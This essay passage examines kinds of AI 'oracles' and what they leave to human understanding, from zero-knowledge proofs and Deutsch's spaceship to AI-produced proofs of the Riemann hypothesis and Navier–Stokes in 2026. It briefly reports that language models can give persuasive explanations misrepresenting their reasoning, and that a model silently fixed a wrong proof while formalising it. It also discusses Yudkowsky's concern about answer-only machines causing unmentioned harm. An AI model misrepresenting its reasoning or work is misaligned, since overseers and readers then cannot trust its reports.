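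Gödel's question was an early form of the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the method he hoped for exists, the answer is yes. Buss argues that it probably doesn't exist. His premises are that discovering mathematics is inherently hard for people and machines, even when they work together, and that some of the hard parts amount to asking whether a statement has a proof of reasonable length. If both are true, no fast method can reliably answer such questions.

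The first premise is close to what Gödel doubted, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares his hope. Recent successes by AI don't settle the question either, because Gödel wanted a method that never misses a proof within the limit. An AI system can find a proof of a famous conjecture and still miss a short proof of something else, so a mathematician may have good reason to keep thinking when it fails. But a machine doesn't have to be that reliable to take over much of the work Gödel described.

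### Being convinced and learning nothing else

People have to trust the answer that Turing's oracle gives. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described what they called a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they are different colours. Ben holds one in each hand and shows them to her. He then puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, so after 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the balls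 differ.

Ben still doesn't know which ball is red. He has learned only that they differ. Before each of Anna's answers, he already knew whether he had swapped the balls. If he had known from the start that she would always be right, he could have written out a record of the whole session without her. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined a proof as zero-knowledge if, whenever the statement is true, the person checking it could have produced an equally convincing record alone. Ben's record is therefore useless for convincing anyone else, since he might have made it up.

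The method also works for mathematics. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to give a zero-knowledge proof that a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Some maps can't be coloured this way, and for a large map it can be very hard to find out whether it can. The person with a colouring hides the colour of each country under a cover. The sceptic picks any two neighbours, looks under their covers and checks that the colours differ. Before the next round, the first person swaps the three colours around at random and covers everything again. The sceptic sees only two different colours chosen at random, which reveals nothing about the rest of the map. But if the colouring has a fault and the map has 1,000 borders, the chance that the sceptic misses it in 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 22,000.

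A computer can turn the question "does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" into a map that has such a colouring only if the answer is yes. Anyone with the proof can work out the colouring, and encryption can replace the covers, provided nobody can break the encryption. Pudlak mentions a related result, the PCP theorem, by which a proof can be written so that a checker can be confident it is correct after reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

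Ben is justified in believing that the balls differ, but he couldn't sort a third ball by colour. Someone who had a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture could put every number theorist in the same position. They would be practically certain that the conjecture was true, but would have learned nothing about why.

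## What each kind of oracle replaces and what it leaves to people

Ben learned a single fact about two balls. An oracle that could predict the outcome of any experiment would give people as many facts as they asked for, but Deutsch uses an imaginary spaceship to argue that they would need theories as much as ever.

### Deutsch's spaceship

Suppose an extraterrestrial scientist visits the Earth and leaves behind a machine that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but never explains anything. People want to use it to build an interstellar spaceship. The machine responds only to descriptions of experiments, so they first have to design a ship themselves and describe a test flight. If the machine predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, it gives no hint of how to prevent this. To work that out, the engineers have to consider what could have gone wrong, which requires understanding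 how the ship was supposed to work. Then they change the design and ask again.

Deutsch's oracle would save engineers a test flight, and perhaps save a test pilot's life. It could also save physicists the cost of running their particle accelerators, but only after someone had a theory and had thought of a way to test it. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories.

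An oracle that predicts the results of experiments would not replace all of them, because people would have to describe each experiment accurately enough to get a useful answer. A line of text might be enough to describe mixing two pure chemicals. A drug trial would require a description of the patients' bodies, and giving them the drug would be easier. Deutsch points out that people already have an oracle like this, the physical world. It gives the result of any experiment to whoever builds the apparatus, but doesn't explain the result.

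His argument depends on this limit more than it first appears. Giving a thousand engineers a large budget and ten years to design a starship is also an experiment, and its outcome is a set of drawings with a report on how the ship works. An oracle that could predict any experiment could therefore supply both the design and the explanation without anyone hiring the engineers. But nobody could type in a description of a thousand engineers. If the oracle already had a complete record of the present state of the world, people would only have to describe what they would change. It could then do the work of an oracle that instructs or explains, at least for anything people could have worked out in ten years.

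Deutsch allows a partial exception for weather forecasts. A bare prediction may serve someone deciding whether to take an umbrella almost as well as a theory of the atmosphere, and AI weather models now test this. But he thinks the exception would hold strictly only if the forecast were complete and perfect. Real forecasts have gaps, which people fill by using the reasons behind them. For example, wind expected because of a distant hurricane justifies more precautions than wind expected because of a nearby area of high pressure.

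### The case for instrumentalism

Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for predicting observations. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the important thing was to predict observations such as the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it "simply doesn't matter" whether physicists attribute these to gravitational fields or to curved space-time. Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, compares instrumentalists to the Inquisition, which let Galileo use Copernicus's system to make predictions as long as he did not claim that the Earth really moved.

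The comparison is unkind to instrumentalists, who have better arguments than the Inquisition had. Many successful theories came with explanations that scientists later rejected. Carnot thought that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his limit on the efficiency of engines survived. Engineers still use Newton's formula for gravity to plan space flights, although physicists no longer believe in a force that acts instantly across empty space. In both cases the predictions outlasted the explanation, so it is reasonable to doubt that today's explanations will last.

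Rival explanations can also make the same predictions. Deutsch believes that quantum theory describes a vast number of parallel universes. Other physicists use the same theory but believe in only one universe, and no experiment has yet settled the matter. An instrumentalist can use quantum theory without taking a side. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the philosopher Carl Hempel called understanding a psychological by-product of science and saw no place for it in the philosophy of science.

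Instrumentalists can also reply that understanding why the spaceship exploded just means knowing which changes would have prevented the explosion, and that the oracle can predict whether any given change would have done so. Suppose the ship has 10,000 parts and one of them is too weak. The engineers describe the same flight with half the parts replaced by much stronger ones. If the oracle now predicts a safe take-off, the weak part is in that half; if not, it is in the other half. By repeating this with the half that contains the weak part, the engineers can find it in at most fourteen questions, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and they don't need to know what the part does.

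This works only if a single part is to blame. Rockets sometimes shake dangerously even though every part meets its specification, because vibrations in the engine's thrust and in the fuel flow reinforce each other. The engineers could still ask about other changes, but the possible changes are endless, and with a theory of vibration they would know where to start.

Deutsch makes a similar point about a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how grass could do this. There are infinitely many theories of this kind, and scientists reject nearly all of them without a test for the same reason. An oracle would make each test almost effortless, but there would still be infinitely many theories to test.

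### Searching without a theory

But a computer can go through a long list by itself. A program can propose a design, get a prediction of how well it would work, keep it if it beats the earlier ones, alter it slightly and repeat. If the predictions are right, the program can find a working design even though nobody has a theory of how the design works.

Krenn and colleagues found their gravitational wave detectors in roughly this way. One laser, two light detectors and four optical elements, such as mirrors, allow 3,000 possible layouts, and with ten elements there are more than 100 million. To avoid checking every layout, the physicists devised a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. Setting a mirror to let all the light through in effect removes it, so a single grid contains many layouts. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as distances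 and laser power. The physicists could reproduce Voyager, a planned upgrade of the American LIGO detectors, by choosing the right settings.

An existing simulator called Finesse served as the oracle. It calculated how sensitive each design would be, while a program ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each adjusting the numbers to improve the result. The project took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The resulting 50 designs beat Voyager even after the physicists had tuned Voyager's settings to each target. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Such a detector can pick up the same event from about 4.1 times as far away, so it covers 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space, which is close to the paper's estimate of a 68.7-fold gain in detections.

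A faster oracle speeds up the search. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, a 2025 paper by a group that includes Krenn, describes a neural network trained to imitate the simulator Finesse. The program searches using the network's quick predictions, checks the most promising designs with Finesse, and trains the network further on the results. Within hours, this method found better designs than direct optimization with Finesse did in five days.

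This is a serious objection to Deutsch, who wrote that his oracle could not design the spaceship. The oracle could not do it alone, but it might with a fairly short program that tries variations and keeps what works. Natural selection produced birds' wings in much the same way, long before anyone had a theory of lift.

The search still needs a goal, a set of possible designs and a measure of success, and in this case people supplied all three. The goals came from astrophysics. One was to detect signals between 10 and 30 hertz, which physicists expect from mergers of black holes left by the earliest stars. The grid set the possible designs, so the search could only find detectors that use light. The measure of success needed the most care. The physicists calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the program often found pathological solutions. They also had to penalise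 designs that sent unreasonably strong light through the optics, because maximising sensitivity alone would not have ruled them out.

The measure also has to reward partial success. A slightly better detector gets a slightly better score, so the program can improve it step by step. But a design that is almost a working starship scores the same as any other heap of metal, just as an alchemist couldn't tell a recipe for gold that almost worked from any other failure. Suppose a design consists of only 1,000 yes-or-no choices and just one combination flies. There are about 10³⁰¹ combinations, and a computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. People could break the problem into stages, such as an engine that produces thrust and a hull that holds air, and score each one, but they would need some idea of how a starship works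 to choose the stages.

So a predicting oracle would leave people less theorising than Deutsch thought, but still some. The amount depends on the problem, and is smallest where people can measure progress and already know roughly what kind of thing they are looking for.

A successful search also covers only one case. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues imagine the discovery of the best material yet for storing energy. The material could transform batteries, but they would not count the discovery as understanding unless chemists could use the principle behind it elsewhere without a computer. The detector project partly achieved this kind of understanding. Its program also removed components that made no difference to the sensitivity, leaving the physicists less to explain. They found that most of the designs they examined send laser light into the detector's arms from the side, whereas LIGO uses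 a beam splitter to divide one laser's light between the arms. One such design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

### Instructions without reasons

With an instructing oracle, nobody would have to set up a search. A short story published online imagines one in a medieval kingdom, where the leading scholar suddenly knows everything. A merchant asks him for a tonic to cure a deadly disease, follows his instructions and grows rich. Doctors come to learn how the cure works, but most go home frustrated, because the scholar talks about "germs" and explains them in even stranger words. A few students stay. Some become good healers, and others take up studies they can't explain to their old colleagues.

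The merchant then hires thousands of craftsmen to build a city of the future. In one ending, the craftsmen never finish, because parts wear out and new craftsmen need years to learn what the last ones were doing. In the other, the city works perfectly, but nobody who lives there knows why. After the scholar dies, a guild maintains the city from his manuals. Its members argue over ambiguous terms and situations the manuals don't cover, and in time they come to treat the manuals as scripture.

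A reader of the story objected that this was too gloomy. The reader argued that useful parts of the city, like the tonic, would spread around the world separately. More importantly, people could ask for the theory, and the scholar might well find it easier to teach the laws of nature than to dictate the design of every device.

The objection is right about length, since a few pages of thermodynamics apply to every heat engine and a separate manual for each engine would fill a library. But the scholar in the story does offer the theory, at least to the doctors, and most of them can't use it. A craftsman can follow an instruction today, whereas a student may need years before he can use the theory, and the merchant pays only for the city. People who want a cure would probably ask for it first and for the theory later, if at all.

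How much they would miss is uncertain. Deutsch argues that a medicine may cure a disease even if nobody knows how it works, but that wiping out the disease requires explanations. Smallpox is at least a partial counterexample, since vaccination came long before the theory behind it. The eradication campaign relied on some knowledge of how smallpox spreads, including the fact that no animal carries it, but it did not need much immunology. An instructing oracle might have provided the plan for the campaign too.

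### Questions that have no answer

In *Ask a Foolish Question*, Sheckley (1953) describes a machine called Answerer, which knows everything but can reply only to valid questions. A biologist spends his life looking for it and finally asks what life is. He learns that his question has no meaning, because "life" is his name for part of something larger. A physicist asks whether the universe is expanding and does no better. The biologist compares them to a man who asks why he was born under Scorpio. Nobody can answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. The story ends: "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer."

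That is true of many questions about theory. An alchemist who asked in what proportions gold contains mercury and sulphur could not get a number, because gold contains neither. But he could ask how to turn lead into gold, because he could recognise both metals without a theory of either. Practical questions avoid Sheckley's problem to the extent that people can recognise what they are asking for.

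Answerer's builders also made it less helpful than it could have been. It can't suggest a better question, and according to the story they should have allowed for this. A good teacher would tell the alchemist that gold is an element and explain what that means. So the biologist's difficulty is largely a reason to want an oracle that explains.

A practical question can be clear and still leave out something important. In the 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses proposals for a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, which many people assume would be safe. He asks whether such a machine would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them as people do. If not, following its answers might achieve the stated goal but destroy something nobody thought to mention. For example, a merchant who asked only for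 the cheapest effective tonic might get one that made his customers infertile.

To weigh the consequences properly, the machine would need something close to a full set of human values. Yudkowsky then wonders why it would need people to ask the questions, since it would know which ones they ought to ask. His argument is about machines that have to choose how to think and what to find out, and he explicitly does not claim that an oracle is impossible to build. The argument is weaker against an imaginary oracle that simply gives correct answers, but the problem of the infertile customers remains.

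People could guard against this by first asking a predicting oracle what would happen if they followed the instructions. They could ask how many customers would die, how many would have children, and what would happen to the river beside the factory. This would catch every harm they thought to ask about, but no others. A theory of how the tonic acts on the body is one of the main ways people come to think of such harms.

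A proving oracle avoids part of the difficulty because anyone with the right software can check a proof before relying on it, whereas the final check of a tonic is to give it to people. But the software checks only the statement someone wrote down, which may not be what they meant, as with the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. It also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Understanding by being told

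An explaining oracle could have spent as long as the doctors wanted telling them what germs are. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctors could have come to understand the cure by being told about it.

In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls people "pessimists" if they think, like Burnyeat, that understanding does not pass from one person to another as knowledge does. Suppose an investigator tells a homeowner that faulty wiring burned down her house. She now knows the cause, but if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, she seems not to understand what happened. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding something means seeing how its parts are related, and that nobody can gain this by taking another person's word. Alison Hills adds that understanding includes being able to draw conclusions about new cases. Someone who understands that a heavy brick broke a window can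 work out that a drop of rain would not have. She thinks such abilities come from practice, like swimming, which people rarely learn from a textbook.

Two philosophers of science give the pessimists some support. As Heidari and Mohseni summarise them, Henk de Regt ties understanding to the skills of the scientists who have it, and Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. On either view, a library of correct explanations that nobody had grasped would add nothing to scientific understanding.

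Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, compares the pessimists' view of passing on understanding to handing someone a corkscrew in pieces. On this view, a person who knows that Fordham University is in the Bronx can pass this on whole, but a person who understands quantum mechanics can pass on only the parts, which the listener has to put together. Grimm replies that the pessimists have chosen hard examples of understanding and easy examples of knowledge. The word "traffic" can be enough to explain a friend's lateness, whereas someone who hears that phonemes can take variant allophones learns nothing unless they already know some linguistics. He argues that successfully passing on either understanding or knowledge depends on how well prepared the listener is.

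*Testifying Understanding* (2015), by the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, makes a related distinction between things that anyone can easily understand from being told and complex things that only an expert can easily understand that way.

Hazlett questions whether abilities are part of understanding. He thinks people can answer questions about climate change because they understand it, so the ability is a result of the understanding. He also denies that every ability takes practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well a steak is cooked by comparing its feel with that of the muscle below the thumb. The muscle feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger and like well-done meat when the thumb touches the little finger. Anyone who has heard this can test a steak correctly the first time. Besides stating that one thing happened because of another, people explain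 with comparisons, examples and answers to the listener's questions, which Hazlett thinks the pessimists' picture of testimony leaves out.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Grimm accepts that nobody can see a connection on another person's behalf, and pessimists can accept that a good teacher helps. Much of the dispute is about whether to call the result "transmission". The practical question about an explaining oracle is how much work it leaves to the listener. Physics students are a rough guide. They have textbooks and teachers who already know the answers, and they still need years of exercises to understand quantum mechanics. A perfect teacher would probably shorten this a good deal, but it is hard to believe that students could then learn it in an afternoon.

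Part of a teacher's skill is working out what the student already believes. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, calls this "epistemic empathy". In one of her examples, a pupil sees flamingos on Lake Constance and assumes they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher realises that he thinks the lake is too cold for them, so she points out that he is wearing a shirt outdoors in November and reminds him of the parrots they saw at school. Malfatti tried a similar remark on a long-outdated version of ChatGPT. It inferred that she wanted an explanation, offered several and, when asked, gave a simpler one for a four-year-old. She thought it acted much as an empathetic teacher would, though it adapted its answers to types of people and did not know her as an individual.

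Whether people could understand every explanation is less clear. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understood something could always pass that understanding on to people, however far it was beyond what experts know today. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) is less optimistic. It suggests that scientific theories could become like chess programs, which beat every human player through calculations that don't correspond to human ideas about chess.

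Chess also provides some hopeful evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns linked to particular plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and helped another AI program choose better moves. Then they found positions that illustrated each pattern and showed them to four leading grandmasters, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

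All four grandmasters afterwards found more of AlphaZero's moves in positions based on the same ideas. The study was small, and a player can find a move without being able to explain it, though the players' comments suggested that they did follow AlphaZero's plans. The method also used examples where a teacher would normally use words. It relied on some of the best-prepared players in the world to work out the ideas for themselves, as both Grimm and the pessimists would expect.

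An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, reports Zagzebski's view that people can tell from the inside whether they understand something, in a way they can't with knowledge. That seems too trusting, since a reader could be satisfied by a misleading explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached their conclusions. It proposes testing an explanation by whether the people who received it can solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before. The doctors in the story could have tested themselves this way by trying to treat a second disease without asking the scholar.

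### Who does which task

The table assumes that each oracle gives correct answers of the kind it is built to give. "People" includes any ordinary software they use. The entries under "Checking it" describe how someone could check an answer without trusting the oracle.

| Oracle | Choosing the question | Stating it | Finding the answer | Checking it | Explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | People | People describe the whole experiment | The oracle gives the outcome, but people or a search program must find a design | People run the experiment | People |
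| Instructing | People | People state the goal and whatever they are not willing to sacrifice for it | The oracle | People follow the instructions and watch for side effects, which may appear late | People |
| Proving | People | People write a formal statement that means what they intend | The oracle | A computer checks the proof, and people check the statement | People |
| Explaining | People, with advice from the oracle if they want it | People, with the oracle correcting false assumptions | The oracle | People test what follows from the explanation and try it on new cases | The oracle gives the reasons, and people still have to grasp them |

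## Mathematics in 2026: answers that arrived before the understanding

When an oracle proves a theorem, people still have to explain it. Mathematicians experienced this in 2026, when AI systems proved famous conjectures faster than anyone could read the proofs. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 1976, when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem.

### The four-colour theorem

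Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof starts from a count anyone can check by hand. If exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map, and the sea counts as a country, then subtracting each country's number of borders from 6 and adding up the results always gives 12. On a cube, six faces with four edges each give 6 × 2 = 12. So at least one country has five borders or fewer, because otherwise the total could not be positive.

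Now suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with three neighbours or fewer. If it did, we could merge that country with one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and split the two again. The neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for the country in the middle. In 1879 Alfred Kempe extended this argument to four neighbours by swapping colours, and thought he had dealt with five neighbours as well. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

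Appel and Haken used a list of well over a thousand larger patterns in place of the country with five neighbours. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these patterns, and they used a computer to show, one pattern at a time, that such a map could not contain any of them. A person can follow this strategy in an afternoon, but it gives no single reason why four colours are enough.

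The proof caused a long controversy. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American topologist William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the printout.

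Thurston may have underestimated the doubts. Some mathematicians distrusted the parts that Appel and Haken had checked by hand, and the group that published a simpler proof in the 1990s had given up on verifying the original. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed the doubt by having a computer check every step of a complete proof. But that proof still had hundreds of cases, so it did not supply the explanation that Thurston thought people wanted.

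*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget why he wrote it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without complete proofs, and had used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. They complained that Thurston had given people ideas but not a full proof, which was the reverse of the complaint about the four-colour theorem. Their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, said he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record.

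### The Riemann hypothesis

Near x, roughly one number in ln x is prime. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number from 2 to a trillion therefore gives an estimate of about 37.6 billion primes, which is only about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis is that this estimate is always about as accurate as it would be if each number x were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln x. For a trillion, the hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.1 million.

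Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

and Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis says that all the other points have real part ½. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the number of primes up to n, and if the real part of the zero is β, the ripple grows roughly like n to the power β. A single zero with real part 0.9 would therefore make the prediction much less accurate for large n.

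AI systems had made two advances on the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year. In August an internal version of Claude showed that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros lie on the line with real part ½. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of a request about the hypothesis itself. In October OpenAI published a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. These results bear on how accurately mathematicians can predict the number of primes below a given value. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, a number with 98 digits. The October result guarantees fewer than ten correct digits in the predicted count, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee about 46.

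Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions describe, for instance, how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

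Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the real one was about 60,000. Thurston estimated that specialists need a few hours or perhaps days to understand a paper of 15 to 20 pages in their own field. At one such paper a day, 60,000 pages would take eight to eleven years.

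The note does give some of the ideas. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in the 1960s for a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, and it is hard to say what differentiating a whole number would mean.

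Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has roughly the same effect as one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted that he could not keep up with Claude near the end, in an area he did not know well, and that he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

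### What the machines could not check

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof an AI system writes in Lean. Torres summarises them as whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step.

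Computers can deal with the last three. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then rechecked every file with the kernel, and used a second, independently written kernel to check the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems the result depends on. The day after the release, the organisations responsible for Lean and for Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced they had full confidence in the proof.

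A person has to answer the first question by reading about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through. The main statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. In Lean every function has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns an arbitrary one at 1, about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, he left this condition out, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, his version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. It is more dangerous when an error makes a statement too easy to prove, as can happen in a formalization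 and did in Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. Reading twenty lines takes only a few minutes, but the reader has to know how the library defines every name in them.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Specialists could read Masullo's argument, but the only one of the two proofs they could rely on was Alpöge's, which they could not yet read.

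### Making the Riemann proof readable

Rubinstein finished the first version of his guide to the Riemann proof, at 164 pages, one day after the release, and the 265-page version a day later. The guide covers only the zeta function. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from three estimates, two of which Rubinstein proves from published theorems. The third is an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. He reduces it to the thirteen unproved hypotheses, which he states in the language of classical number theory, and works out the simplest case in full. A number theorist can therefore see how the last part of the argument works and exactly what is still missing from the written account.

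Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the shorter Lean version with Claude. They produced a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and one that is easier for people to read, which is about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. They rewrote the original quickly, which suggests that much of its length came from how Alpöge and Claude had worked. Alpöge had said that most of it was probably unnecessary.

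By 1 December, eleven days after the proof was released, the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre. The lecture shows that an expert could already say something useful about the argument, but it is little evidence that the audience could use it.

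In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years. He wrote this on the day of the release, before anyone had shortened the proof, so his estimate may be too pessimistic. But shortening the code does not explain the proof, and by early December nobody had written a complete account for human readers.

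### Navier–Stokes and a proof that changed in translation

On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. A digested proof is one whose main ideas mathematicians can explain to one another and use elsewhere. The Riemann proof was the least digested. The other two results concern the Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. In both cases the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning break down after a finite time, for instance because its speed becomes infinite.

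Tao ranked the Euler result first. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI heavily but had written a proof that people could read. Tao ranked Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof second. Its strategy was clear. The computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But the paper still needed proper writing. All three results had Alpöge as an author, made heavy use of AI and had a version in Lean, so the ranking probably reflects how much work people had put into the written argument.

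On 8 September, OpenAI announced its own proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes, which answered one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, and that the two had started from a programme of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI released both a written paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't check the paper.

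They give a simple example of what can go wrong. For x ≥ −1, the expression

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative. They gave an AI model a wrong proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the expression is 1. When they asked the model to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was right.

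OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs, one in a written paper and one in Lean, differ in a similar way. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean proof uses m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the Lean proof has a different estimate for the effect of pressure and derives it differently.

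Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Even if it were, the theorem would hold, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates. The mismatch matters for understanding because mathematicians learn from the written paper. No computer has checked every argument in it, so they will have to check it in the usual way.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem, and cannot be done even with the stronger oracles that come after Turing's. This worst-case result rules out a method that always produces a faithful translation, but we can infer little from it about how hard it would be to match one particular paper with its Lean version.

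### Hundreds of answers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of the results, each from one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

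Forty-two per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. Aaronson noted in November that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean proofs, but none with them.

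Some of the new papers also rely on one another. One of the most important shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the corresponding fact for whole numbers since 1970. The new proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other papers from the same release, which a reader must also understand or take on trust.

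*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, collected first responses to the solutions. Xiaolei Wu opened the group theory section and found nearly all the field's major open problems. Henry Wilton cared about at least a dozen of the listed problems and expected that checking and digesting their proofs would take months. He added that the quality of the writing varied wildly.

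### Can an answer spoil a problem?

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao said he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further progress. He had recently considered it one of the most promising problems for AI, which could help to solve it and prepare the next advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a proof that the equations can or can't blow up would change little for them. The problem is valuable mainly because working on it produces mathematics that people can use later.

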